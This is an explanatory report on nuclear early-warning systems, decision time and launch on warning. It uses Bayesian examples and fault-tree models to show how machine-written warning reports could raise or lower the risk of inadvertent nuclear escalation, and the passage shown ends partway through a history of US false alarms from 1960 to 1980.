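# False attack warnings and the risk of escalation when machines write the first report

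## How attack warnings are made and how long leaders have to act on them

Early warning means detecting a possible missile attack and reporting it to the people who would have to respond. The term also covers the satellites, radars, computers and staff involved. The United States and the Soviet Union built early warning systems during the Cold War, after long-range missiles had cut the time between a launch and an explosion on another continent to about half an hour. Early warning produces a first report, which is the first message to decision-makers that an attack or other grave threat may be under way.

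A first report can be wrong in two ways. A false alarm, or false positive, warns of an attack that is not happening. A missed attack, or false negative, is a real attack that the warning system fails to report. Making a sensor more sensitive reduces missed attacks but increases false alarms. In 1983, a Soviet system registered sunlight on clouds as five American missiles. Messmer (2025) uses this episode in *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* to explain why analysts worry about false alarms. A state that acted on one could start a war. Strategists call an increase in the intensity or scope of a conflict escalation, and they call it inadvertent escalation when nobody intended it.

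Computers have helped produce attack warning reports for decades, but they now also write parts that people used to write.

### From a launch to a president

The American warning chain is unusually well documented. *Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment* (Chambers, Warden and colleagues, 2019), a study that Congress required, describes it, drawing on 33 interviews with officials, former commanders and other experts.

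If a missile leaves a silo in Russia, its exhaust burns hot enough for an infrared satellite to detect it within a minute or two. Computers turn the signal into a track, an estimate of where the object came from and where it is heading. Later in the flight, long-range radars in places such as Alaska, Greenland and the United Kingdom can pick up the missile itself. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) points out that software does much of the detecting and tracking, but people still interpret the result.

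Analysts on duty then judge how large the attack would be and how likely the data are to be wrong. They also consider the international situation, and examine a signal more closely if an attack would make no political sense. The rules also require independent confirmation, which the American military calls dual phenomenology. This means a second warning from a source with different causes of error. For example, sunlight on a cloud can cause a false reading in an infrared sensor but does not affect radar.

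If the signal passes these checks, officers open a conference call. Advisers usually confer before the president joins, and the process can end there if they trace the warning to an error. Otherwise, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024), the president speaks with the secretary of defense, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and other advisers, and the head of US Strategic Command, which runs the nuclear forces, explains the options for retaliation. Only the president can order a launch, and neither the military nor Congress can overrule the order.

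Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) refers to the systems leaders use to receive warnings and to decide on and order the use of nuclear weapons. Shanahan, a retired US Air Force general, says in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (2025) that the Air Force alone has more than 100 separate NC3 systems. Yet in the most urgent case, the president would probably be briefed by voice or video call. Chambers and colleagues considered this poor support compared with the computer models that presidents see when a hurricane approaches. They reported that the Air Force was leading work on a decision-support system, software that gathers, summarises or ranks information for the person making a decision.

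### The minutes

Decision time is the number of minutes a leader has to decide after detection, assessment and transmission, before it is too late to respond. It is calculated from the missile's flight time, about which there is little dispute. The Congressional Research Service puts flight time at around 30 minutes for a missile launched from Russian territory and about 15 minutes for one launched from a submarine near the American coast.

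Detecting a launch takes up the first part of the time available. The Department of Defense's *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China 2025* (2025) repeats reports that China's newer satellites detect a missile within 90 seconds of launch and that an alert reaches a command centre within three to four minutes.

Launching the retaliating missiles takes up the last part of the available time. Bruce Blair, a former launch officer who became a leading analyst of nuclear command, estimated that land-based Minuteman missiles fire two minutes after the order and submarines fifteen. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit group, puts the submarine figure at twelve. Submarines at sea can survive an attack and launch later, so the deadline depends on the land-based missiles, which also have to get clear of the incoming warheads. In a declassified 1975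 RAND study, published by the National Security Archive (2019), Minutemen reach high altitude about seven minutes after the president's decision.

Subtracting seven minutes from thirty leaves, in theory, 23 minutes for the satellite, the radar, the analysts, the conference and the president together. Estimates of the president's share are much lower. The Congressional Research Service reports that analysts expect less than 10 minutes. Blair, writing in The Japan Times in 2017, also put the maximum at 10 minutes. Lewis, in *Is Launch Under Attack Feasible?*, estimates "at best 2-3 minutes" once officers have established that the attack is real. Chambers and colleagues give only "a limited number of minutes" in the public text of their study, which also has a classified annex.

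| Stage | Minutes | Whose figure |
|---|---|---|
| Flight from Russian territory | about 30 | Congressional Research Service, official |
| Flight from a nearby submarine | about 15 | Congressional Research Service, official |
| Alert reaches a command centre (China) | 3 to 4 after launch | Department of Defense, official but repeating other reports |
| Minuteman fires after the order | 2 | Blair, analyst |
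| Minuteman at high altitude after the decision | about 7 | RAND, 1975 study |
| President's share, land-based missile | under 10 | Analysts, via the Congressional Research Service |
| President's share, land-based missile | 2 to 3 at best | Lewis, analyst |

For the submarine missile, the same subtraction leaves eight minutes for everything. If the alert took three or four minutes to reach a command centre, as in the Chinese figures, analysts, advisers and the president would have four or five minutes between them. This estimate is rough because it combines figures from different countries and decades, but correcting for that seems unlikely to produce a comfortable margin.

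Some nuclear decisions allow more time. Chambers and colleagues think a president is more likely to face the choice after an enemy has used a nuclear weapon in a regional war, when the pressure would be to respond within hours or a few days. The president would then have time to read written reports, and there would be more of them to read.

### Launch on warning

The minutes matter so much because leaders may want to launch on warning, which means firing nuclear weapons on the evidence of a warning, before any enemy warhead has landed. American officials more often say "launch under attack", though both terms are used inconsistently. The option appeared with the first warning radars, which gave about fifteen minutes' notice according to the National Security Archive, and it entered American war plans under Presidents Carter and Reagan. It appeals to its supporters because missiles in silos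 sit at fixed locations the enemy knows, while bombers can take off and submarines can hide. Supporters also argue that an attacker who cannot count on destroying those missiles on the ground has less reason to attack.

The United States retains the ability to launch its nuclear missiles before an incoming attack lands. Officials wrote in the Department of Defense's *Report on the Nuclear Employment Strategy of the United States* (2024) that the country does not depend on this ability for a credible response, and that planners should keep reducing any pressure to use it. That guidance may change. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. to Embrace Limited Nuclear War in New Guidance* (2026), the Pentagon was planning revisions in August 2026 that would put more emphasis on tactical nuclear weapons and limited strikes. Russia's published 2024 deterrence doctrine lists reliable information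 about a ballistic missile attack on Russian territory among the conditions for nuclear use, which leaves room for a launch before impact. China is building a similar capability, which its military calls early warning counterstrike. The Pentagon assessed in 2025 that China probably made progress towards it in 2024, and that its forces fired several long-range missiles in quick succession that December, as such an operation would require.

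Under launch on warning, a leader decides from the warning report alone, before any explosion could confirm that the attack is real. Blair noted that nobody can reverse the launch order once it has gone out.

Analysts disagree about how dangerous this is. Critics of prompt launch, whose case the Congressional Research Service summarises, point out that the United States received several false warnings during the Cold War and that a president who had launched in response to one within the half hour would have started a nuclear war. Chambers and colleagues consider a massive launch against a nonexistent threat extremely unlikely. They argue that staff identified every past false missile warning before it required a presidential decision, and that even a president with a mistaken assessment would seldom have good reason to fire everything.

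Much of that reassurance rests on the analysts' sense of context, which helps most in quiet times. In peacetime the base rate, or the likelihood of an attack before any warning arrives, is so low that even a very good detector will produce mostly false alarms, and experienced officers know it. During a war between nuclear powers, an attack is more plausible, so a false report of one is easier to believe. Chambers and colleagues themselves rate a misreading in the middle of a conflict as the greater risk.

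### Sensors, intelligence and public alerts

A missile warning, which comes from satellites and radars, is only one kind of first report. It quickly shows that something is flying and roughly where it will land, but it gives little evidence of why anyone launched it.

Analysts write intelligence reports from intercepted messages, photographs, agents' accounts and the routine movements of foreign forces. These reports may arrive hours or days before any launch, and they often concern intentions, such as whether a state is preparing a nuclear strike. Leaders therefore have more time to act but weaker evidence. Such a report can also lead a government that expects a strike to consider destroying the enemy's weapons first.

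A public alert goes out by phone, siren or broadcast. Officials may learn of it at the same time as the public, and foreign governments can see it too. News reports and forgeries can spread the same way. Shanahan warns of fabricated audio or video of a political or military leader making a statement about a crisis.

Intelligence can supplement sensor data in an American attack assessment. This is sensible, but an alarming intelligence report on Monday may make analysts more likely to believe a doubtful satellite signal on Tuesday. The agreement between the two would then be weaker evidence of an attack than it seemed.

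### Templates, scores and prose

Machines can write a first report in at least three ways, and each can go wrong in its own way. The oldest uses a fixed message template. When a reading crosses a threshold or an operator picks an item from a menu, software fills in a time, a place and a type of threat. The wording is predictable, but a message based on wrong input looks exactly like a correct one.

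A computed score is a number or grade attached to a warning. In September 2026 the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the military, was seeking software to produce "confidence-scored alerts" about space and missile threats. *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* (Peck, 2026) reports that the unit wanted results on screen within five seconds of the data's arrival, and preferably within two. The software would combine video, satellite images, radar and classified intelligence reports into one assessment, a process known as fusion. The output could go to an analyst or straight into automated command systems.

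A confidence score helps only if it is well calibrated, meaning that the stated confidence matches how often the alerts prove real. For example, about nine in ten alerts marked as 90 per cent certain should be real. Checking this for nuclear attacks is nearly impossible because there have been no real nuclear missile attacks to count.

Fusion can also weaken independent confirmation, as Richter and Tom (2026) explain in *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture*, a study of Chinese technical writing. If one model combines satellite and radar data into a single verdict, an officer may no longer be able to tell whether the radar alone would have raised the alarm. Richter and Tom acknowledge that fusion also reduces the effect of noise in any one sensor and keeps working when one fails. They suspect that China may prefer fused verdicts to two separate confirmations,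 but they infer this from published research and do not claim high confidence in it.

The newest way to produce an attack warning is to have a language model write it. A language model is an AI system that takes in text and generates text in response, such as the model behind a chatbot. It can summarise a hundred reports in a paragraph that reads like an analyst's. It can also hallucinate, or present a false statement as fact, and readers may not be able to tell from the style that the statement is false.

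Language models are more likely to influence attack warnings through intelligence reports than through satellite systems. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025) summarises a February 2025 workshop at which specialists agreed that older, rule-based AI already combines data for American early warning. They could not tell whether the government was considering generative models for nuclear command, control and communications (NC3). Shanahan saw no evidence that any nuclear state intended to build AI directly into NC3 systems, which is consistent with the workshop's account only if Shanahan does not count rule-based software as AI. Shanahan worries instead that a model's text may pass into an ordinary intelligence assessment, and from there into nuclear planning, without being labelled as machine-written.

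### Time and force

Machine-written reports could give leaders more or less time to decide. Messmer thinks that faster analysis could give them more, and Richter and Tom find that some Chinese analysts hope for the same. Participants in the 2025 workshop feared that quick machine assessments would instead encourage quick decisions and speed up a conflict. Both could be right. If machines save three minutes of analysis, the president gains that time only if nobody further along the chain uses it up and the other side does not speed up as well.

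Machine-written reports could make the use of force more likely even if they don't reduce the time a leader has to decide. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough, might lead tired staff to pass on a wrong assessment. Agahi adds that software good at spotting launches may lack the political context needed to tell a test from an attack. But the same technology could make force less likely by recognising a faulty sensor or ruling out a false track before anyone alerts the president. A report that understates the threat, however, may lead a leader not to act against a real attack.

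## What probability and timing predict about machine-written warnings

How much a leader should believe an alarm depends on how accurate the warning system is and how likely an attack was before the alarm. Bayes' rule combines the two to give the probability that the attack is real. It also shows when a second report should change the leader's mind and when it adds nothing. This matters more now that software can produce a second report in seconds.

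### What one alarm is worth

Bayes' rule starts from the base rate and adjusts it by how much more often the alarm sounds during an attack than on a day without one. If A stands for an attack and W for a warning, then

P(A | W) = P(W | A) × P(A) ÷ (P(W | A) × P(A) + P(W | not A) × P(not A))

P(A | W) is the probability of an attack given a warning. It equals the probability of a true alarm divided by the probability of any alarm, true or false.

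Nobody knows the real numbers, so these are only an illustration. Suppose the chance of an attack on a given day is 1 in 100,000. The system detects 99 per cent of attacks, and on a day without an attack it has a 1 in 1,000 chance of raising a false alarm. Over ten million days there would be 100 attacks, and the system would catch 99 of them and raise about 10,000 false alarms. Only 99 of roughly 10,100 alarms would be real, so a single alarm would mean about a 1 per cent chance of attack.

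The same calculation is quicker with odds. Before the alarm, the odds of an attack are 1 to 99,999. The alarm is 990 times as likely on a day with an attack as on a day without one (0.99 divided by 0.001), so it multiplies the odds by 990. They become 990 to 99,999, or about 1 to 101.

Suppose two nuclear powers are in a crisis and the chance of an attack that day is 1 in 1,000. An alarm from the same equipment raises the odds of an attack from 1:999 to 990:999, a chance of about 50 per cent. An officer who learned over years of peacetime duty that alarms are nearly always false, and so assumed this one was too, would be right only about half the time.

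A crisis may also change how often the equipment goes wrong. Messmer considers the difference between peacetime and crisis data one of the main obstacles to making AI safe for nuclear decision-making. Developers can measure a false alarm rate on thousands of ordinary days, but a crisis brings unusual troop movements, more aircraft and perhaps deliberate jamming. If these raised the false alarm rate to 1 in 100, the chance of a real attack after the crisis alarm would be 9 per cent instead of 50. Staff would have too few past crises to tell which figure was right.

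### Copies and confirmations

A second alarm of the same quality, from an independent source, multiplies the odds of an attack by 990 again. On the ordinary day, the odds become 980,100 to 99,999, and the probability of an attack rises from 1 per cent after the first alarm to about 91 per cent. This is the statistical case for requiring radar to confirm what a satellite has reported.

A negative result from the second source is just as informative, because the source would miss only one attack in 100. On the ordinary day, a negative result would lower the chance of an attack to about 1 in 10,000. In the crisis, where the chance starts at 50 per cent, a positive result would raise it to 99.9 per cent and a negative one would lower it to about 1 per cent.

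A second report that only rewrites the first would appear whether or not the attack was real, so it multiplies the odds of a real attack by one and leaves the chance at 1 per cent.

In many real cases, the second alarm is neither a copy of the first nor a fully independent confirmation. The figure of 91 per cent assumes that after a false first alarm, the second system has a 1 in 1,000 chance of also raising a false alarm. If a shared weakness increased that chance to 1 in 100, the probability of a real attack after two alarms would be about 50 per cent. If it were 1 in 10, the probability would be about 9 per cent. Two systems can therefore look separate on an organisation chart, and almost always fail separately, yet provide much weaker confirmation than their users expect.

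Counting the same evidence more than once is a serious problem when a language model combines reports. A faulty satellite reading might set off an alert, which a duty officer summarises for a regional command. An intelligence office quotes the summary, and a journalist hears about it and writes a story. A language model that collects all four texts could then write that several sources indicate a launch, although all four rest on one reading. Someone who treated just two of them as independent would put the chance of an attack at 91 per cent when the right answer was 1 per cent.

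Forwarding a report adds no new evidence, but people have always mistaken copies for independent confirmation, and software could make this mistake harder to catch. Staff who see the same paragraph twice will probably recognise it, but a language model rephrases what it summarises, which removes the repeated wording. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026) describes a false report about a Chinese ship that circulated across the US military.

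Separate sensors can also lose their independence if similar software interprets their data. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019), in *A Stable Nuclear Future?*, point out that an adversary can craft data that makes a deep neural network, the type of software behind most recent AI, misidentify something with high confidence. They found this weakness throughout the networks then in wide use and knew of no complete solution. If networks of the same design read the satellite images and the radar tracks, one deception might fool both. Agreement between two language models deserves similar suspicion, because they may have learned from much the same text.

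The adversary can even supply the false confirmation unintentionally. In an account published by the Nuclear Age Peace Foundation, an American disarmament group, one side receives a false alarm and raises the readiness of its forces while it checks. The other side notices and takes precautions. The first side detects those precautions, which seem to confirm the original alarm. Satellites and radars may report all these movements accurately, but the false alarm caused the precautions that seem to confirm it.

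### False alarms against missed attacks

The table shows the trade-off between false alarms and missed attacks for three settings of an imaginary detector. The middle row describes the detector from the earlier example, and all the numbers are illustrative.

| Setting | Attacks missed | False alarms | Chance that one alarm is real, ordinary day | Chance that one alarm is real, crisis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
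| Sensitive | 1 in 1,000 | about 4 a year | 0.1% | 9% |
| Middle | 1 in 100 | one every 3 years | 1% | 50% |
| Strict | 1 in 10 | one every 27 years | 8% | 90% |

Staff who deal with the sensitive setting's four false alarms a year may come to expect them and then dismiss a real one. That setting may therefore not be the safest, even for someone who fears a surprise attack. Richard Betts, a political scientist who studied intelligence failures, argued in the 1970s that more sensitive warning systems produce more false alarms, which make people less responsive to warnings.

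How sensitive an alarm should be depends on what people will do with it. If an alarm only wakes a few analysts, a false one does little harm and a sensitive setting makes sense. But a mistaken launch would start a nuclear war, while a state that waited through a real attack would probably still have its submarines. A leader who judges a mistaken launch to be a hundred times worse than a mistaken delay should launch only if the chance of an attack is above 99 per cent. Even two independent alarms on an ordinary day would raise the chance only to 91 per cent, though two in a crisis would be enough to pass 99 per cent.

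Better technology can reduce both false alarms and missed attacks. Agahi cites software that Northrop Grumman, an American arms manufacturer, was developing for the US Space Force in 2024. It uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to estimate whether the object is a missile. Other software could compare the infrared signature of a suspected launch with those of known missiles. If such tools cut false alarms to a tenth without missing more attacks, a single alarm on an ordinary day would mean a 9 per cent chance of attack. That would be a large improvement, but ten in eleven such alarms would still be false.

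Written assessments involve the same trade-off between missed attacks and false alarms. A summary can call a launch possible, likely or imminent, and a developer who penalises a language model for leaving out threats will probably get more alarming summaries. An operator can look up a radar's threshold, but a language model's threshold depends on its training and instructions, and may change when a supplier updates the model. Staff could estimate it by testing the model on many old cases with known outcomes and counting both kinds of error, although none of those cases would be a nuclear attack.

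### Models of inadvertent nuclear war

Several researchers have tried to calculate how often false alarms might lead to war. In *Accidental Nuclear War*, Wallace, Crissey and Sennott (1986) examined false alarm data from NORAD, the American and Canadian command that watches for attacks on North America. Assuming that the superpowers had a policy of launch on warning, they concluded that a false alarm severe enough to trigger a strategic attack would occur about 50 per cent of the time during a lengthy crisis. They recommended that the superpowers dismantle missiles with short flight times and improve communications with each other.

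Wallace and colleagues wrote about the Cold War. Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013), in *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War*, built a more detailed model for the United States and Russia. Its two main parts are a fault tree and a Poisson process. A fault tree is a diagram that works backwards from a disaster through the combinations of events that could cause it. An inadvertent war of this kind requires an event that resembles an attack, a failure to recognise the event as harmless and a decision to launch. The Poisson process represents false alarms as events that happen at random, independently of each other and at a steady average rate.

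If such alarms arrive at an average rate r, the chance of at least one during a time t is 1 − e^(−rt), where e is about 2.718. By this formula, the 1986 estimate of a 50 per cent chance in a 60-day crisis corresponds to one sufficiently severe alarm every 87 days on average. At the same rate, a ten-day crisis would have an 11 per cent chance of producing one. Ending a crisis quickly would therefore remove much of the risk, even without better equipment.

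Barrett and colleagues used public information about warning systems and past near misses to estimate how often the two countries enter a crisis, how often false alarms occur and how leaders respond. In the appendix to their article, they assume that officers in a crisis would be highly confident of an attack after a single sensor reported one, and would treat the loss of a sensor as a sign of attack. Treating a lost sensor this way has some logic, since an attacker might well destroy sensors first, but it means that a power failure could count as evidence of war when people are most ready to believe it.

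Baum reports, in a summary for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), that two changes lowered the risk of inadvertent war in the model. The first was for each country to move its submarines further from the other's border, which gives the other side longer to check an alarm. The second was for both countries to lower their alert levels for part of the time. Baum does not recommend either change, because each could affect other risks, including that of a deliberate nuclear war.

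A simplified version of such a model shows where machine-written reports would matter. Suppose ten false alarms a year reach duty officers, one in 1,000 gets through all the checks, and a leader would launch in response to one in ten of those. These invented figures imply one inadvertent war every 1,000 years. If persuasive reports doubled both the share of false alarms that got through the checks and the chance that the leader would believe them and launch, the risk would quadruple to one war every 250 years. Software that filtered out half the false alarms at the start would halve that risk to one war every 500 years, still twice the original.

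The least supported number in any such calculation is the chance that a leader launches. No leader has launched nuclear weapons because of a false alarm, so researchers must rely on judgement. Public data are scarce even for the earlier steps. Barrett and colleagues had yearly American figures for one type of warning conference from 1977 to 1983, and found little on Soviet or Russian equivalents. They also assumed that procedures had stayed much the same since about 1975.

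The assumption that alarms are independent is also doubtful. A faulty component may fail repeatedly until someone replaces it, and false alarms may cluster in a crisis because there is more military activity to misread. Barrett's *False Alarms, True Dangers?* lists training exercises, weather and malfunctions among the events a state could mistake for an attack. Exercises, at least, are likely to be more frequent and more frightening when relations are bad. If alarms do cluster in crises, a model that spreads them evenly over the years would understate the danger during a crisis.

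We cannot tell from history how large the risk was. *What Are the Odds* (Lundgren, 2018) uses Bayes' theorem and other statistical reasoning to estimate an expected probability of nuclear war above 50 per cent over 66 years, or roughly 1 per cent a year. This estimate includes wars that grow out of a crisis or a conventional war as well as those that begin with a false alarm. By contrast, *The Hazards of Operations Involving Nuclear Weapons during the Cold War*, a historical overview, finds that none of the false alarms it discusses posed a large danger of accidental nuclear war.

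The absence of a nuclear war in those years is weaker evidence of a low risk than it seems. If the yearly risk were 1 per cent, the world would have about a 50 per cent chance of avoiding nuclear war for 66 years. If it were 0.1 per cent, the chance would be about 94 per cent. By Bayes' rule, 66 years without a nuclear war should therefore increase the odds in favour of the lower estimate over the higher one by a factor of less than two.

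Hellman, in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, explains why engineers accept this kind of modelling anyway. It can estimate the risk of a catastrophe that has never happened by breaking it into a sequence of smaller events, and it can reveal overlooked routes to disaster. Nuclear power and spaceflight already use the method, but Hellman sees significant challenges in applying it to nuclear deterrence. The models of inadvertent war seem most useful for revealing routes to disaster. They identify which steps matter and which changes would help, but their overall probabilities could easily be wrong by a factor of ten.

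### Accidents in complex systems

Fault trees include only the failures their designers think of. The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some systems will produce accidents nobody foresaw, however careful their operators are. These systems are complex, so small faults in different parts can combine in unexpected ways, and tightly coupled, so each step follows the last too quickly for anyone to intervene.

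The political scientist Scott Sagan applied this theory to American nuclear forces in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), comparing it with other researchers' view that organisations could run dangerous technology safely through backup systems, constant training and a strong safety culture. Sagan concluded that the record of nuclear near misses fitted Perrow's account better. Backups were part of the trouble because an extra safety device adds complexity, can hide a fault in the main system, and may encourage people to relax if they expect someone else to catch the error.

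A language model that reads every incoming channel would make a warning system more complex in Perrow's sense. Satellite data, radar data and intelligence reports, which only analysts used to combine, would affect each other inside software, where their interactions are harder to trace. If the model's text went straight to commanders, the system would also become more tightly coupled. A model that only checked other people's reports for errors, and could be switched off without stopping anything else, would add much less complexity and coupling.

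Horowitz and colleagues point to a more optimistic precedent, the safety gains from automation in airliners and nuclear power plants. They mainly had in mind older, rule-based software, which works well in predictable settings and poorly in new ones. Airlines also learn from millions of flights, including many minor failures. Nuclear warning systems have operated in few crises and no nuclear attacks, so the comparison supports automating routine checks more than automating the judgement of whether a war has begun.

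### Whether faster reports leave more time

Horowitz and colleagues also argue that automation, properly used, can "buy more time for decision-makers in a crisis". Software can process information quickly and help operators identify a threat sooner. The need for this may be growing, as Agahi expects satellites and radars to collect more data than analysts can get through in a crisis. Peters (2026), in *AI in the nuclear fight?*, adds that AI could help people understand how a conflict might escalate, although responsible actors cannot hand a computer the decision to use nuclear weapons. Such understanding would help leaders use their time better, even if it didn't give them more time.

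Extra minutes help mainly by allowing an independent check. In the crisis example, a leader with one alarm faces a 50 per cent chance that the attack is real, and waiting for the second sensor either raises this to 99.9 per cent or lowers it to 1 per cent. But a radar cannot detect a missile until it comes into view, and faster software does not make that happen sooner. If analysts save three minutes, the chance of a mistake falls sharply when the president's advisers spend that time waiting for the radar. If the advisers instead call three minutes sooner, the president learns of the alarm before there is any radar evidence that might refute it.

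The minutes may also not remain free. In *Impact of Military Artificial Intelligence on Nuclear Escalation Risk* (2025), a paper for SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, Chernavskikh and Palayer argue that military AI may shorten decision times even if no state uses it in its nuclear systems. In a conventional war, faster tools could push commanders to react faster, and opaque recommendations could bias them towards acting. Conventional and nuclear forces also share equipment. The United States uses the same early warning satellites to detect nuclear and non-nuclear attacks, and Russia's Iskander launchers can fire missiles with either kind of warhead. A cyberattack meant to help in a conventional battle could therefore look like an attack on a state's nuclear deterrent.

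Chernavskikh and Palayer also mention the danger of a deliberate strike. If a state's assessments indicate that a nuclear attack is imminent, it may see a pre-emptive strike on the opponent's nuclear weapons as its best option. The assessment behind that strike could still be false. Shortening the analysis time would not help prevent this if analysts saved time by not asking where the assessment came from.

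Slovic and Lin (2026), in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, argue that warnings, images and interpretations can now arrive faster than anyone can digest them. In a hypothetical exercise they describe, AI correctly detects that mobile missile launchers are moving, but a worried official has to guess why and wonders whether the other side is preparing something.

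Slovic and Lin support their argument with a survey experiment on nearly 3,000 American adults. The participants read about a winnable ground war with Iran and a nuclear strike on a city that would end the war sooner and spare American troops. Support for the strike was 31.6 per cent among participants told it would kill 100,000 civilians and 27.6 per cent among those told it would kill 2 million. When the participants later saw both strikes side by side, support for the larger one fell to 5.1 per cent, but support for using some nuclear option rose to 40 per cent. All the participants had the casualty figures, so better information would not have corrected these judgements. The experiment involved members of the public with no deadline and no AI, so it is limited evidence of how a president would react to a missile warning, but it gives a reason to doubt that accuracy and extra minutes are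 enough by themselves.

Generative software can write scenarios about the future as well as summaries of the present, so it could distort every part of the calculation in Bayes' rule. Planners who keep reading vivid scenarios in which a naval incident leads to a nuclear strike may start to treat such a strike as more likely than the evidence warrants. A planner who came to treat a 1 in 100,000 chance as 1 in 1,000 would then take a single alarm to mean a 50 per cent chance of attack.

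The software could also make an ambiguous action look clearly hostile. When Iran retaliated against an American base in Qatar in 2025, it designed the attack to avoid casualties, and human analysts recognised the restraint. A model without that context might have described the attack simply as aggression. Finally, one state might prepare for a strike because its software forecast one, and its opponent's software might report the preparations as a threat. The two forecasts would then seem to confirm each other, as the precautions do after a false alarm.

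The same software could instead list peaceful explanations for an unusual movement or show an analyst that three reports have one origin. It could also slow decisions. In a 2024 Taiwan crisis wargame hosted by the Carnegie Endowment, an American research institute, leaders delayed their decisions while they examined the reasoning behind AI recommendations. Such a delay would be welcome if the recommendation was to attack, but dangerous if it was to move people out of the way of a real missile.

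Whether faster analysis gives leaders more time depends on what sets the deadline. A missile already in flight takes as long to arrive however fast either side's computers are, so a state that analyses its sensor data sooner gains minutes, provided its staff keep them for checking. Intelligence reports may leave leaders days or even weeks, by Shanahan's account, but that deadline depends on how soon each side fears the other will act, and faster analysis on both sides could bring it forward. The hopeful view is therefore stronger for missile warnings, and the pessimistic view is stronger for intelligence reports, which language models are more likely to write.

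Adopting automation may also be riskiest where warning time is shortest. Horowitz and colleagues expect states that doubt their ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack to accept more dangerous forms of automation. Neighbours such as India and Pakistan already have less warning because missiles travel only a short distance between them. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* lists arms racing and machine speed among the ways AI could make people more likely to choose war, but dismisses the idea that AI itself will start a nuclear war any time soon.

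### A test of the two views

Timed exercises could show which view is right by recording the order and timing of three events: the first report, the completion of an independent check, and the first step that the opponent could see or that nobody could reverse. If AI gives leaders more time, more teams should finish the check before they take such a step. If others use up the saved minutes, teams should take the step earlier and finish the check no sooner relative to it. Measuring only how quickly a report reaches the leader would not help, since both sides expect it to arrive sooner.

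The exercise would need two opposing sides. Organisers could give the software to neither team, one team or both, and assign teams to these conditions at random. If a benefit appeared when one team had the software but disappeared when both had it, that would mean the faster opponent had used up the time saved. If the benefit disappeared even against a slow opponent, that would point to the team's own habits, such as calling the leader earlier. The organisers would also have to include some real attacks among the false alarms, because otherwise a team that ignored every warning would get a perfect score.

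## False warnings in the United States, 1960 to 1980

Between 1960 and 1980, American warning systems falsely reported Soviet missile attacks several times. Declassified memos and two official investigations document some of these false alarms almost minute by minute. In June 1980, the equipment that wrote the messages put false numbers in them, although the sensors worked and the analysis was right.

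### Thule and the moon

The Ballistic Missile Early Warning System was a chain of large radars that watched for Soviet missiles coming over the Arctic. The Air Force planned three sites and built the one at Thule in Greenland first, as the Air Defense Command's *History of BMEWS 1957-1964* records. On 5 October 1960, during the system's first year, the Thule radar picked up echoes from the moon and reported a missile attack.

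A radar calculates distance from the time an echo takes to return. An echo from a missile 5,000 kilometres away returns in about a thirtieth of a second, while one from the moon takes about two and a half seconds. By then the radar has sent out many more pulses. Equipment not designed to handle such a late echo can match it to a recent pulse and place the object far too close.

The official record of the alarm is *The Evolution of U.S. Strategic Command and Control and Warning* (1975), a formerly top-secret history by the Institute for Defense Analyses. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) published excerpts from that history and adds only that staff quickly realized the report was false.

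Popular accounts give much more detail but disagree about most of it. Wright (2015), in *The Moon and Nuclear War*, reports that the signals indicated a massive attack with 99.9 per cent certainty. Gulf News' *The Sun, the Moon and a 46-Cent Chip* reports "dozens" of objects, while Time reports more than a hundred. A 1973 book quoted by Det danske Fredsakademi, a Danish peace organisation, describes crews fuelling missiles and scrambling aircraft during a twenty-minute alarm.

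The accounts also differ on how officers recognised the error. In Time's version, the computers gave no launch point or predicted impact points for the objects. In Today I Found Out's *That Time the Moon Nearly Started WWIII*, a popular retelling, a NORAD commander asks where the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev is and learns that he is at the United Nations in New York. The conversation may be embellished, but Khrushchev's visit was a good reason to doubt the warning. Officers could make both checks without a second kind of sensor, such as missile warning satellites, which the United States did not yet have in service.

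If the figure of 99.9 per cent is right, it is an early example of a badly calibrated confidence score. The radar was new and nobody had seen a real missile attack, so the number probably measured only how closely the signals matched what the designers expected an attack to look like.

In *Questions From Your NMCC Visit*, national security adviser Zbigniew Brzezinski (1978) told President Jimmy Carter that there had been seven false alarms since 1960, the last in December 1976, and that NORAD's commander had put no confidence in any of them. The moon rising over Greenland had not kept setting off the alarm, so engineers had evidently found a way to discount lunar echoes.

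### Conferences and counts

Those seven alarms were a tiny fraction of the signals that officers had to examine. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, by Senators Hart and Goldwater (1980), gives counts for each level of the procedure that the military used to assess a possible attack.

The lowest level of warning conference was a missile display conference, a call between duty officers at four command posts: NORAD, Strategic Air Command (which controlled the bombers and land-based missiles), the Pentagon and the Pentagon's backup site in Maryland. A threat assessment conference brought in more senior officials, such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and started precautions to help forces survive an attack. A missile attack conference would have brought in the president.

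| Type of conference | 1979 | January to June 1980 |
|---|---|---|
| Missile display, routine | 1,544 | 2,159 |
| Missile display, possible threat to North America | 78 | 69 |
| Threat assessment | 2 | 2 |
| Missile attack | 0 | 0 |

Officers held a routine conference when a sensor detected something other than a threatening or ambiguous launch, or when staff moved or adjusted a sensor. They held about four a day in 1979 and twelve a day in the first half of 1980, but Hart and Goldwater did not explain the increase. Possible threats came up once or twice a week in 1979 and more than twice a week in early 1980, and none was an attack. The figures for routine conferences exclude errors by computers and communications equipment, which NORAD thought happened two or three times a year. Nobody had kept records of those errors before June 1980.

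Two of the four threat assessment conferences began when a sensor detected a real object. On 3 October 1979 a radar at Mount Hebo in Oregon picked up part of an old rocket that was about to fall out of orbit. *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning* (Odom, 1979) reports that the radar indicated with high confidence that a submarine had launched a missile, which would land 150 nautical miles off the Oregon coast. William Odom, Brzezinski's military assistant, joined the call at four in the morning.

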